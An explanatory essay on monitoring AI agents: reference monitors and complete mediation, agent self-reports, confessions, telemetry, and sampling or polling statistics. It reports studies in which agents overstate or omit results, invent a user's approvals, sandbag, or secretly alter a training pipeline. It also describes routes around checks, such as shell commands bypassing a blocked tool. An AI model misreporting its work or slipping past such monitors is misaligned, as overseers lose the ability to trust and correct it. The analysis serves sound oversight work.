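# Mandatory Mediation and Voluntary Self-Reporting in the Monitoring of AI Agents

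## What it means to intercept every action

Monitoring an AI agent means observing what a language model does through software and, in some arrangements, stopping an action before it takes effect. Under mandatory mediation, an action governed by a rule cannot take effect until it passes a check that the agent cannot opt out of. Under voluntary self-reporting, the people in charge learn of an action only if the agent states or logs it. Many monitors fall between the two, checking a sample of actions, checking at intervals, or checking only the actions that pass through one piece of software. The question of how much a monitor catches is older than AI agents, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from computer security research of the 1970s.

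### One agent, one approved address

A language model takes in a sequence of text fragments and returns probabilities for the next one. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this function has no side effects, so the model by itself changes nothing in the world. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software called the harness, which receives each action the model proposes, runs it and returns the result to the model. The model usually proposes an action as a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The action's effect is whatever then changes outside the model, such as a file written, a message sent or a payment taken.

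Suppose a company gives a coding agent the task of fixing a bug and then sending a short status report to one approved address. The rule is that the agent may send nothing anywhere else. The agent can reach the network in three ways:

- an HTTP tool, a function that takes a web address and some content and transmits the content;
- a shell command, a line of text that the harness hands to the operating system, where several ordinary programs can open a network connection;
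- a script, a small program in a file, which the shell runs.

When the agent runs a script, the tool call may contain only the script's name. The script does the sending, and one call can produce no transmissions or several hundred, so the number of tool calls is a poor measure of how many actions the agent took.

### Scope and coverage

The policy scope is the set of actions that a rule is meant to govern, whether or not any monitor observes them. In the example, it contains every transmission from the agent's machine to another, including the permitted report, because a check has to evaluate the report before allowing it. Whoever writes the rule must decide whether fetching a web page counts as sending, since the request carries some text to the server. The scope has to come from the rule. If a team defines it as "all calls to the HTTP tool" and then puts its check in that tool, the check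 will intercept everything in scope by definition, which doesn't show whether it intercepts every action the rule was meant to govern.

With S for the set of actions in scope and M for the set that the monitor intercepts, coverage is the share of S that falls in M:

coverage = |M ∩ S| / |S|

If the agent makes 20 transmissions in a day, 17 through the HTTP tool, two by shell commands and one from a script, a check inside the HTTP tool has a coverage of 17/20, or 0.85. That check may also intercept hundreds of requests to a test server on the same machine, but these don't count toward coverage because they never leave the machine and so belong to M but not to S. The denominator is harder to get than the numerator because the monitor's own log omits the actions the monitor missed. Counting S therefore requires an effect record, which is evidence of what happened that comes from neither the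 agent nor the monitor.

Complete mediation is a stronger property than a measured coverage of 1. It holds when every route to every effect in scope passes through the check, each time. Suppose that the next day the agent happens to send all its traffic through the HTTP tool. Coverage rises to 1, even though the shell and the script still lead to the network unchecked. Complete mediation must also hold for actions the agent could have taken but didn't, which coverage does not measure. A single missed transmission disproves complete mediation, but no number of intercepted ones can prove it, especially if the agent's behavior may change with the task or the model version. To establish it, one has to list the routes rather than count events.

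### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that no program can bypass comes from military computing. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel advising the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The panel worried most about malicious users who already had legitimate access and could write and run programs. A barrier around the machine would not stop them. The defence had to be part of whatever controlled the running of programs, and it had to let each program refer only to the other programs and data that an outside authority had approved for its user.

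Anderson called this concept the reference monitor, and the hardware and software that implement it the reference validation mechanism. The permissions can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough that people can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete.

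Anderson reasoned that if designers suspend the requirement of constant invocation for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. In the running example, a company might exempt the shell because developers cannot work without it. The shell and every program it can start would then be part of the apparatus, and nobody is going to analyse all of that. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, extends the requirement to the operating system itself and demands, more strictly, that the mechanism be small enough to prove correct.

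Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the check either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded. An AI agent's harness has much the same defect if it checks addresses in its HTTP tool but lets shell commands through.

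Anderson was more hopeful about systems that did less. He thought a database that only answered queries could be secure on existing machines, provided that the check covered every reference to the data, users could not do general programming, and the people who built and maintained the system were trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a check in the HTTP tool could be adequate for an agent with no other way to reach the network. This reasoning no longer applies if the agent also has a shell, because a shell allows general programming.

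Anderson also doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system as a test. Although a successful break-in reveals flaws, a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown, since it may reflect only the team's skill.

### Complete mediation as a design principle

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement of constant invocation its usual name, complete mediation. It is one of their eight design principles and requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They added that the check has to work during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running, and that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They also wanted designers to be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by storing an earlier ruling, because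 the authority behind it may have changed. If the company in the example withdraws its approval of the address at noon, a check that reuses the morning's answer will go on letting reports through.

Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses anything that nobody has permitted. The rule about one approved address follows this principle, whereas a list of forbidden addresses would leave open any address its author forgot.

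Recent writers on agents have adopted these principles with little change. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, stress that each attempt must be checked, not only the first, and propose a firewall that examines every message between an agent and outside services. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes going further by mediating every step of the agent's loop, at seven points from forming a plan to writing the audit record. This is because individually permitted actions, such as reading a confidential file and later sending a message, can add up to something nobody authorised. Tallam argues that the design's guarantees follow from its structure but does not prove them formally.

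### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that observes every action cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies can be enforced by a mechanism that watches the steps of a running system (the "target") and halts it when it is about to break the policy. Such a mechanism can base its decision only on what the target has done so far, not on what it will do later or might have done instead.

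Schneider represents each run of the target as a sequence of steps and defines a policy as a test on the whole set of runs that the target can produce. For a monitor of this kind to enforce the policy, three conditions must hold:

1. There is a test p that applies to one run at a time, and the policy holds exactly when every run passes p.
2. If an unfinished run fails p, every continuation of it fails as well. The target might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation stand in the hope that later steps will repair it.
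3. If a run fails p, it already fails after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, meaning they require that no "bad thing" happens during any run. In Basin's (2012) simpler restatement, inspecting the sequence of actions must be enough to decide compliance, and nothing bad may happen in any initial part of a compliant run.

The rule in the example is a safety property because a violation, a transmission to an unapproved address, is visible at a definite step in a single run. Two related rules are not. "The status report must eventually arrive" fails because any unfinished run could still deliver the report, so there is no step at which a monitor could declare a violation. "The report must reveal nothing about customer data" fails because it concerns information flow. Whether the report's wording depends on the data is a matter of how it would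 have read if the data had been different, which a single run cannot show. A monitor can enforce a cruder rule that implies the desired one, but this also blocks harmless runs.

Schneider's own example of such a cruder rule forbids sending after a file has been read. The monitor for it needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where sending is allowed, and moves to "file read" at the first reading operation. The second state has no permitted transition for a send, so an attempt to send halts the target. This logic takes only a few lines to write, but defining "send" is harder, because the monitor is correct only if it recognises every message that leaves as a send. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition must include them all.

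His result also assumes that the monitor can stop the target and that the target cannot alter the monitor. The first assumption rules out some policies that formally count as safety properties. For example, a monitor cannot guarantee that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after it halts the program.

### Seeing, ruling in time, and ruling rightly

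Discussions of monitoring often conflate three separate questions: whether the monitor checks every action in scope, whether it decides before the action takes effect, and whether its rule is correct. A complete network log includes every transmission, but an engineer who reads it afterward is too late to stop any of them. The check in the HTTP tool decides in time, but only for traffic that passes through it. A check on all outgoing traffic might cover everything and decide in time, yet still let data out because someone approved a whole domain when the policy specified one address.

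Mediation is distinct from enforcement. Mediation requires the check to lie on the path to the effect. Enforcing a policy also requires that the check's verdict be binding and that the rule it applies match the policy. Operators sometimes run a new check in a mode that records its verdicts without acting on them, so that they can find false alarms before the check starts blocking actions. During that period, the check is on the path of every action but enforces nothing. A mistake in the rule, such as a wrong address list, takes a minute to correct once somebody notices it. An unmediated route, which reaches an effect in scope without passing the check, is harder to find because it leaves no entry in the check's log.

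### Who writes the record, and when

Monitors also differ in who or what writes the record on which they rely. The table applies five possibilities to the coding agent.

| Writer of the record | What the record can contain | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whatever the agent states about its transmissions | Anything it leaves out or misdescribes |
| The harness | Tool calls that its programmers chose to instrument, such as the address given to the HTTP tool or the text of a shell command | What a script does after the shell starts it |
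| A gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools or the network | Requests that pass through the gateway | Requests that go another way |
| The operating system | Attempts by any program, scripts included, to open a file or a connection | The purpose of a connection and, if the program encrypts it, the content |
| The receiving service | Messages that arrive there | Messages to every other service |

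Only the model's record is fully voluntary, and the accuracy of such reports has to be measured. The harness writes its telemetry automatically, but that does not make the record independent. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues examined, the agent's own tools can modify the files containing the transcript that serves as an audit log.

Monitors also differ in timing. A monitor can hold an action until it allows or rejects it, record the action as it happens without holding it, check at intervals, or review a record afterwards. Most of the five writers can supply a monitor at more than one of these times. A harness, for example, can refuse a tool call or only log it. The receiving service is more limited. It can reject a message on arrival, but by then the data has left the agent's machine, so any rule against sending it has already been broken.

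### Prompt rules against Anderson's requirements

The easiest way to impose the rule about the approved address is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input. Li and colleagues judge this method and ten others by Anderson's requirements, which they call non-bypassable, tamper-proof and verifiable. Prompt rules fail all three. Nothing forces the model to obey a rule it has read, so the rule is bypassable. It is not tamper-proof either, since the model reads it in the same input as a bug report, and a sentence planted in that report may cancel it. Verification fails because a neural network decides what the rule achieves, and nobody can check a network line by line as one would a short program.

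Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text with delimiters, gets the same verdict. The assessment is not quite consistent for methods that train the model to rank some instructions above others, or to separate instructions from data. According to the text, every defence in the model's input fails on all counts, but in the accompanying table these trained defences get a partial mark for being non-bypassable. The partial mark is fair as a description of behaviour, since training may well make a model ignore planted text more often, but it does not bring the method closer to Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked.

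Defences outside the model do better. Host sandboxes, formal policy engines and a language for writing runtime constraints meet all three requirements in the table. Hooks, pieces of code that the harness runs at each tool call, are rated non-bypassable and tamper-proof but only partly verifiable. Li and colleagues note that these ratings apply to mechanisms, not whole systems. The difference is large in practice, because an external check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. In their experiments on three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a file write that the file tool blocked succeeded when the agent used the shell. The shell could also reach internal network hosts, with no policy on outgoing traffic.

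The assessment is limited as evidence because it is mostly an argument about where enforcement takes place, and the paper reports no attack success rates. It therefore doesn't show how often an agent would break a rule in its prompt, though this may be rare. But compliance is different from coverage. A prompt rule intercepts nothing, so its coverage is 0 even if every transmission in a month goes to the approved address. If a transmission went elsewhere, the rule would leave no record of it.

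Another language model can judge each action before the harness runs it. This judge is separate from the agent and, unlike a prompt, can block an action. However, its input includes the action's text, which the agent wrote.

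## When the agent reports on itself

An agent can report on its own actions in four ways. The model may summarize its work at the end of the task, call a logging tool along the way, or admit to a breach when asked afterwards. The harness may also record telemetry while the model works. This telemetry does not depend on the model's choice, but it covers only the steps that programmers chose in advance to log.

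### The closing summary

A run usually ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, which the harness shows to the user. The model determines what this message includes. Its earlier tool calls and their results are normally in its context, but no mechanism ensures that the message matches them. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example fixes the bug, sends the status report to the approved address, and runs a script that also sends a debugging file somewhere else. "I fixed the bug and sent the report" would be true but would omit the violation. If the script printed nothing, the agent's context may not show that the extra file was sent.

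In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how often such summaries are wrong in real use. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and obtained 435 work reports, at most one per session. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. The lack of a test did not by itself count against a claim.

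The same researchers classified the errors in 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to a different branch from the one under review. Dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 further user turns on average. Only 13 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed.

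That last figure is less reassuring for monitoring than it looks, because the study counts only claims and so misses an agent that sends a file and never mentions it. The 339 cases also leave out every error that no user noticed.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured omissions directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files and to say how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if the tool output showed that even one line unique to that file had reached the agent. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%) across twelve models. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent falsely claimed a full review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap.

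Models differed in how they misled. Claude Opus 5 misled in 36 incomplete runs, always by falsely claiming full coverage. Grok-4.6 misled in 62, and in 54 of those it did not mention the gap. A checker that looks for false statements could therefore catch all 36 of the Opus runs but only eight of the Grok runs. The overall rates should not be applied to ordinary work, because the researchers built demanding scenarios after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

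*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of sessions. The study covers 8,600 real sessions from SWE-chat and the group's own work, but the write-up is inconsistent about whether the 1.8% is a share of all of them or only of those from SWE-chat. A language model judged each transcript, and a second one challenged the verdicts of severe misconduct. The rate is far lower than the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but the two results don't conflict, because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim. Transluce's figure includes only cases where the agent misled the user blatantly and persistently or where the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into production. Transluce also found omissions harder to catch than false statements, because the judge has to search the whole transcript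 to confirm that something is missing.

All three studies check the agent's words against the transcript, and software can do much of this work. A detector that Yang and colleagues built found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But a transcript contains only what the harness recorded. If a script sent the debugging file silently, the summary and the transcript would agree, and the detector would have nothing to flag.

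Agents' admissions that they fell short seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator can usually believe an agent that says it failed.

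### A tool the model may call

Developers can also give the model a function for logging an action or asking a person to approve it. It works as follows:

1. The harness lists the function among the available tools, and the system prompt says when to use it.
2. The model judges whether its next action falls under that instruction.
3. If it thinks so, it calls the function with a description of the action, and the harness stores the description or shows it to a person.
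4. The model then carries out the action through a separate tool call.

The model therefore decides at step 2 whether an entry exists and at step 3 what it contains. It can act without logging, log an action it never takes, or describe the action wrongly. If the HTTP tool works without approval, an approval function of this kind doesn't control whether the call happens, though it is easily mistaken for mandatory mediation. The harness would have to refuse the HTTP call until approval arrived, and that check would still cover only the HTTP tool.

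An agent's record of a user's approvals can be false, as in one session that Transluce examined. The user had started a workflow in which the agent was supposed to interview the user through a question tool and write the answers into a file that other agents would treat as settled. The tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent attributed a specific choice to the user each time, then committed a file of decisions that the user had never made. The user found out only by asking where the answers had come from.

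Requiring an agent to fill in a form does not ensure that it reports missing data. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) tested the model gpt-5.6-sol on 100 synthetic logs. In each log, a tool had accepted a broad data query but never returned its results, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. Rocchia told the model to answer and to append a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. The model noted the missing results in only 29 of the 100 records and wrote in the other 71 that nothing remained open. With a shorter form that lacked this section, it noted the gap in five records. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs in that check.

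In a second run on the same logs, the model wrote the record and the prose answer in one pass. Both mentioned the gap in 30 cases and both omitted it in 70, so the record never revealed a gap that the prose had left out. This comparison was exploratory and covers one model in one scenario, and Rocchia wrote the form being tested. It suggests that requiring an entry ensures that the entry exists, but not that it contains the relevant fact.

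### Why omissions are not random

Completeness, the share of all actions that appear in a log, is a misleading measure of a voluntary log because an agent can report nearly everything it does and still omit most of its violations. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which break a rule, and logs 99% of the ordinary actions but only 20% of the violations. Its log is about 98% complete but leaves out 8 of the 10 violations.

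| | Actions | Logged | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990 | 980 | 10 |
| Violations | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 982 | 18 |

The log is 98.2% complete but omits 8 of the 10 violations. If the 18 omissions were random, they would include 0.18 violations on average. An auditor who estimated the violation rate from the log would get 2 in 982, or about 0.2%, when the true rate is 1%.

With v for the share of actions that are violations, a for the logging rate of ordinary actions and b for that of violations,

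completeness = (1 − v)a + vb

Since v is 0.01 in the example, b can change completeness by at most one percentage point. Completeness would be 98.0% if the agent logged no violations and 99.0% if it logged every one. Measuring completeness therefore tells a team almost nothing about b. To estimate b, the team needs to count how many violations the agent logged from a set that the team found or planted by other means.

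There are several reasons to expect b to be lower than a. One mistake can cause both the violation and the omission: an agent that doesn't think of a web request as sending will neither hold the request back nor log it. Hostile text in a bug report can influence both the agent's actions and its log. Training may also contribute, since rewarding work that looks finished also rewards leaving out whatever makes it look unfinished. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this may explain their results, but they did not test it.

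Telemetry can have the same bias even though no model chooses what gets recorded. If violations happen mostly inside scripts, and the harness records little of what scripts do, violations will be missing from the telemetry more often than ordinary tool calls.

The most direct evidence of selective reporting comes from *Do AI models want to be watched?* by Labelbox, a training-data company, which gave models a monitoring tool they could call to report misbehaviour. Requiring them to use it had uneven effects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from no reports to about 22% in one arrangement, while gpt-oss-120b filed reports in about 72% of cases when only about 57% warranted one. Offering an incentive raised the average number of reports to about 147% of the number warranted, but the increase consisted entirely of low-severity cases. An operator who only counted reports would see over-reporting and miss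 that the models still reported almost no medium-severity misbehaviour and never reported a high-severity case.

### Trained admissions

However, b does not have to stay below a, and training can try to raise it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, a "confession", about its answer. After the model answers, a system message asks it to list the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it.

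Here the operator decides that there will be a report by requesting one. The model still selects which instructions to list and writes the entry for each, so the report can leave out an instruction or wrongly state that the model followed one.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is the easier way to earn the confession reward, so a model that has learned to fool the grader of its work has less reason to fool the judge of its confession. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of deceiving the grader. The trick then has the higher expected reward. To confess honestly, the model only has to show how the trick worked, which is easy to write and verify. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more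 on average than a lie that works half the time.

OpenAI's researchers tested this by training the model with a weak judge grading both outputs. One task asked for sentences with specified numbers of words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count, and the judge became worse at noticing the model's failures. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. This result supports the argument, though in a setting where the misconduct was easy to demonstrate.

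OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied, rather than a share of the model's violations. To take invented figures, if the model broke instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations (b = 0.89, in the terms used above). If it broke them in only 10% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 44% of its violations (b = 0.56).

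According to OpenAI, almost all the misses came from confusion, where an instruction was ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is evidence against deliberate concealment in these tests, but the model still cannot report a violation that it doesn't recognise.

In a follow-up with somewhat improved training, Barak and colleagues found that confessions identified bad behaviour more often than before on most tests. The exception was a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The model usually admitted that its answers were wrong but left out the purpose that made them a violation, which was to avoid scoring too high to be deployed.

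In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool during a task when they covertly misbehave. With GPT-4.1, the rate of undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6%, though the agent still decides whether to make the call. Honesty about small matters may also carry over to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), GPT-4.1 was trained to admit factual mistakes when asked, and afterwards it also tended to admit hidden objectives under questioning.

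Direct questions can help even without such training. In an Anthropic case study on covert sabotage, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a training pipeline, let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Rocchia similarly found that a model that rarely volunteered a gap acknowledged it every time it was asked. But the operator has to know what to ask, and in both cases the answer comes after the action has taken effect.

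### Harness telemetry

Telemetry works differently because ordinary code writes it. When a tool call reaches the harness, one instrumented step records the tool's name and arguments, and another records the outcome and duration after the tool finishes. The model does not control whether this code runs. Programmers decide which steps to instrument, and whoever configures the harness decides which records it exports. Claude Code has separate switches for counters, log events such as prompts and tool results, and traces, which are still in beta. GitHub lets enterprises enforce telemetry settings that users of supported coding clients cannot override. This prevents gaps caused by users turning telemetry off, but not gaps caused by programmers leaving steps uninstrumented.

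The main limit is that the harness does not log what happens inside the programs it starts. When the agent calls the shell, the harness launches a subprocess (a separate running program), which may start others. None of these programs contains the harness's logging code, so the harness records only the launch and the result, typically an exit status and some text. In the example, the telemetry would show the script as one successful shell command and would omit its transmissions.

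Holmwood (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the telemetry of Claude Code on Windows with the traffic between the harness and the model, and with the operating system's record of every program that starts. In the baseline test, a single harmless command, all three sources showed the call, but the telemetry contained the command the model had proposed, while the operating system recorded a longer one. The harness had wrapped the proposal in its own instructions, including one that wrote a temporary file. In another test, the command contained a variable. The telemetry recorded the variable's name, and only the operating system's record showed the value the shell had substituted for it.

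Holmwood also found 27 program starts in one run that matched no entry in the telemetry or the traffic. The harness itself had started 26 of them, mostly to run version-control commands and inspect the machine. These weren't actions by the model, let alone violations, but anyone relying on the telemetry would have missed them. The telemetry also recorded a success that an external tool had reported, although the tool had done nothing.

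These demonstrations used one harness on one operating system, and Holmwood wrote several of the prompts to make the sources disagree, so the results do not show how often the sources would disagree in ordinary use. The fuller record also has a drawback. A session with one tool call produced around 900 process events, most of which had nothing to do with the agent.

### What self-reports add

Despite these weaknesses, self-reports contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. The operating system can record that a program opened a connection, but not that the agent did so because it mistook an old address in the documentation for the current one. Holmwood, who trusts the operating system's record most, concedes that it doesn't show the intent behind an action. An operator deciding whether to correct the documentation, rewrite the prompt or withdraw the agent's access needs that explanation,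 even if it is only the agent's version.

An agent can also flag doubts. If it isn't sure whether the rule allows a report to be sent as an attachment, saying so may reveal an ambiguity that the rule's writers never noticed. Unlike a list of tool calls, the confession format has a place for such doubts.

A free-form report can even reveal conduct that no rule anticipated, because the agent can mention something odd without having to categorize it. How well this works in practice is doubtful. Barak and colleagues warn that confessions may miss problems nobody thought to ask about because of their fixed structure, and they consider the model's chain of thought (its working notes) better suited to revealing them. An open question such as "what else did you do that the user might object to?" might help, but a model won't report conduct it doesn't recognize as objectionable.

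An agent's admission of a violation is worth investigating even if it turns out to be a false alarm. But a report that lists no violations should not lead anyone to skip a check they would otherwise have made, since the violations most worth finding may be the ones the agent is least likely to report.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring once the system is in use. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months.

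Whether the duty covers an agent depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that fixes bugs in ordinary business software normally would not. The duty was due to apply to the uses listed in the Act from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

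Harness telemetry fits the word "automatically" better than a logging tool that the model is free not to call, which would be a poor basis for compliance. But Article 12 states the purposes of logging and, except for certain biometric systems, does not list the events a log must contain, so it is open to dispute whether a log that ends at the launch of a script is detailed enough.

Article 12 also does not require a check before an action takes effect. A system that recorded every transmission to an unapproved address and blocked none of them could satisfy Article 12. The Act's separate provisions on human oversight require that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system or stop it, which is different from approving each action in advance.

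## Sampling, polling and review after the fact

An operator who does not want to rely on an agent's own reports can choose what to examine. Examining everything as it happens takes a lot of resources, so the operator may instead review a random sample of the agent's actions, inspect the machine at intervals, or store a full log and read it later. These methods do not usually delay or block actions. They differ in what they miss, and the size of the difference can be calculated with elementary probability.

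### Reviewing a random share of actions

Suppose that software selects each action for review with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose also that the reviewer, who may be a person or another model, recognises every violation among the selected actions. Any one violation escapes review with probability 1 − p. Because the selections are independent, all k violations escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the reviewer sees at least one of them with probability

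1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.05 this comes to 5% for one violation, 51% for 14 and 95% for 59. The table gives the numbers for other values of p.

| Share of actions reviewed | Chance of seeing a lone violation | Violations needed for at least an even chance of seeing one | Violations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 |

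For small p, the last column is close to 3/p. The average number of violations up to and including the first one reviewed is 1/p, or 20 at a 5% sampling rate. That may be soon enough if an agent sends hundreds of small files to the wrong address, but it doesn't help when a single violation, such as deleting a production database, does serious damage.

Reviewers also miss some of the violations they examine. If they recognise only a share r, pr replaces p in the formula. At p = 0.05 and r = 0.8, it takes 74 violations rather than 59 to reach a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

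The formula also assumes that the software can select any action in scope. In the earlier example, a 5% sample of the HTTP tool's log gives each of the 17 transmissions in it a 5% chance of review and the three sent by other routes no chance. A larger sample of the same log would still miss those three. The selection should also happen outside the agent and after the action, because if the agent could predict which actions a reviewer would read, it could behave differently in the rest.

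### Sampling whole sessions

Individually harmless actions can add up to a violation, so an operator may prefer to select whole sessions and have the reviewer read each one in full.

The chance of detection then depends on how many sessions contain a violation. With m such sessions, it is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If 14 violations fall in 14 different sessions and the reviewer samples 5% of sessions, the chance of seeing at least one violation is 51%, as before. If the 14 violations fall in three sessions, the chance is 14%, and if they all fall in one, it is 5%.

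The reviewer sees an average of 0.7 violations in every case (14 × 0.05). When all 14 are in one session, however, the reviewer sees all of them 5% of the time and none the other 95%. Violations probably do cluster, since an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may repeat the mistake at every step. One compromise is to select individual actions but show the reviewer the steps around each one. This keeps the 51% chance of seeing at least one violation even if all 14 are in one session, but gives the reviewer more to read.

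Network engineers sample much smaller units called packets, the pieces into which a network divides a message. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of logging one packet in every 1,000. At that rate, a status report that fills ten packets has a 1% chance of appearing in the log at all. A transfer needs about 3,000 packets for a 95% chance, which is roughly 4.5 megabytes if each packet holds 1,500 bytes. Packet sampling therefore suits the detection of bulk transfers, but it would usually miss a password, which fits in a single packet.

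### When the sample contains no violations

A clean sample is still evidence about how common violations are. If the true share of violations is q, a random sample of n actions contains none with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such samples would come out clean.

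A reviewer who finds no violations in 300 actions can put the violation rate below about 1%. If the operator's agents take 100,000 actions a day, there could still be about 1,000 violations a day. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the reviewer would have to check 30,000 actions and find no violations. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of violations, the bound after n clean reviews rises from 3/n to 3/(nr).

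When the operator samples sessions, n is the number of sessions rather than actions, because actions in the same session are not independent of one another. If a reviewer reads 300 sessions of 40 actions each and finds no violations, the bound is 3/300 rather than 3/12,000, so the operator can claim that fewer than about 1% of sessions contain a violation. This claim applies only to the agent and kind of work sampled, so the operator has to restart the count after a change of model.

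Serious violations can be so rare that a random sample is likely to miss them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems on the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Mondaq's *Capture The Flag, Capture The Company Data*, which does not name the company, reports that the review behind the disclosure covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, or one in about 47,000 runs. A random 5% sample, about 7,050 runs, would have had only a 14% chance of including any of the three. If it had included none, the rule of three would have given an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about 60 such runs in the full set.

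### Inspecting the state at intervals

Polling means inspecting a system at intervals, for example by listing its files, open connections and running programs. A poll shows the system's state at one moment, so it can reveal an action only if the action is still under way or a trace of it remains.

Suppose a state lasts d seconds and the polls come every T seconds, with no relation between their timing and the start of the state. The wait from the start of the state to the next poll is then equally likely to have any length between 0 and T. The poll catches the state if that wait is shorter than d, which happens with probability

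min(1, d/T)

A poll that runs once a minute has a 5% chance of catching a connection that stays open for three seconds. It will always find a file that the agent creates and leaves in place, on average 30 seconds after the file is created. If the agent opens k short connections at unrelated times, the sampling formula applies with d/T in place of p, so the poll has a 51% chance of catching at least one of 14 three-second connections.

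The calculation fails if the polls and the agent's activity follow the same clock. Scheduled jobs often start exactly on the minute. If such a job opens a connection for three seconds and every poll runs thirty seconds past the minute, the polls will never catch it. Polling at a random moment within each minute avoids this, but two successive polls can then be almost two minutes apart, so only a state that lasts at least two minutes (2T) is certain to be caught.

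The work of polling increases in direct proportion to its frequency. A poll every three seconds would catch every three-second connection but would require 20 times as many inspections as one every minute. Polling a running total often takes less work. A list of open connections does not include one that closed ten seconds ago, but a running total of the bytes the machine has sent will have risen. The increase shows the operator that there is traffic to explain, but does not identify the program or the destination.

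### Events that a recorder loses

A log meant to be complete can become a sample by accident. A recorder usually holds incoming events in a buffer, a fixed amount of memory, before writing them to storage. If events arrive faster than the recorder can write them, the buffer fills and the recorder discards some events.

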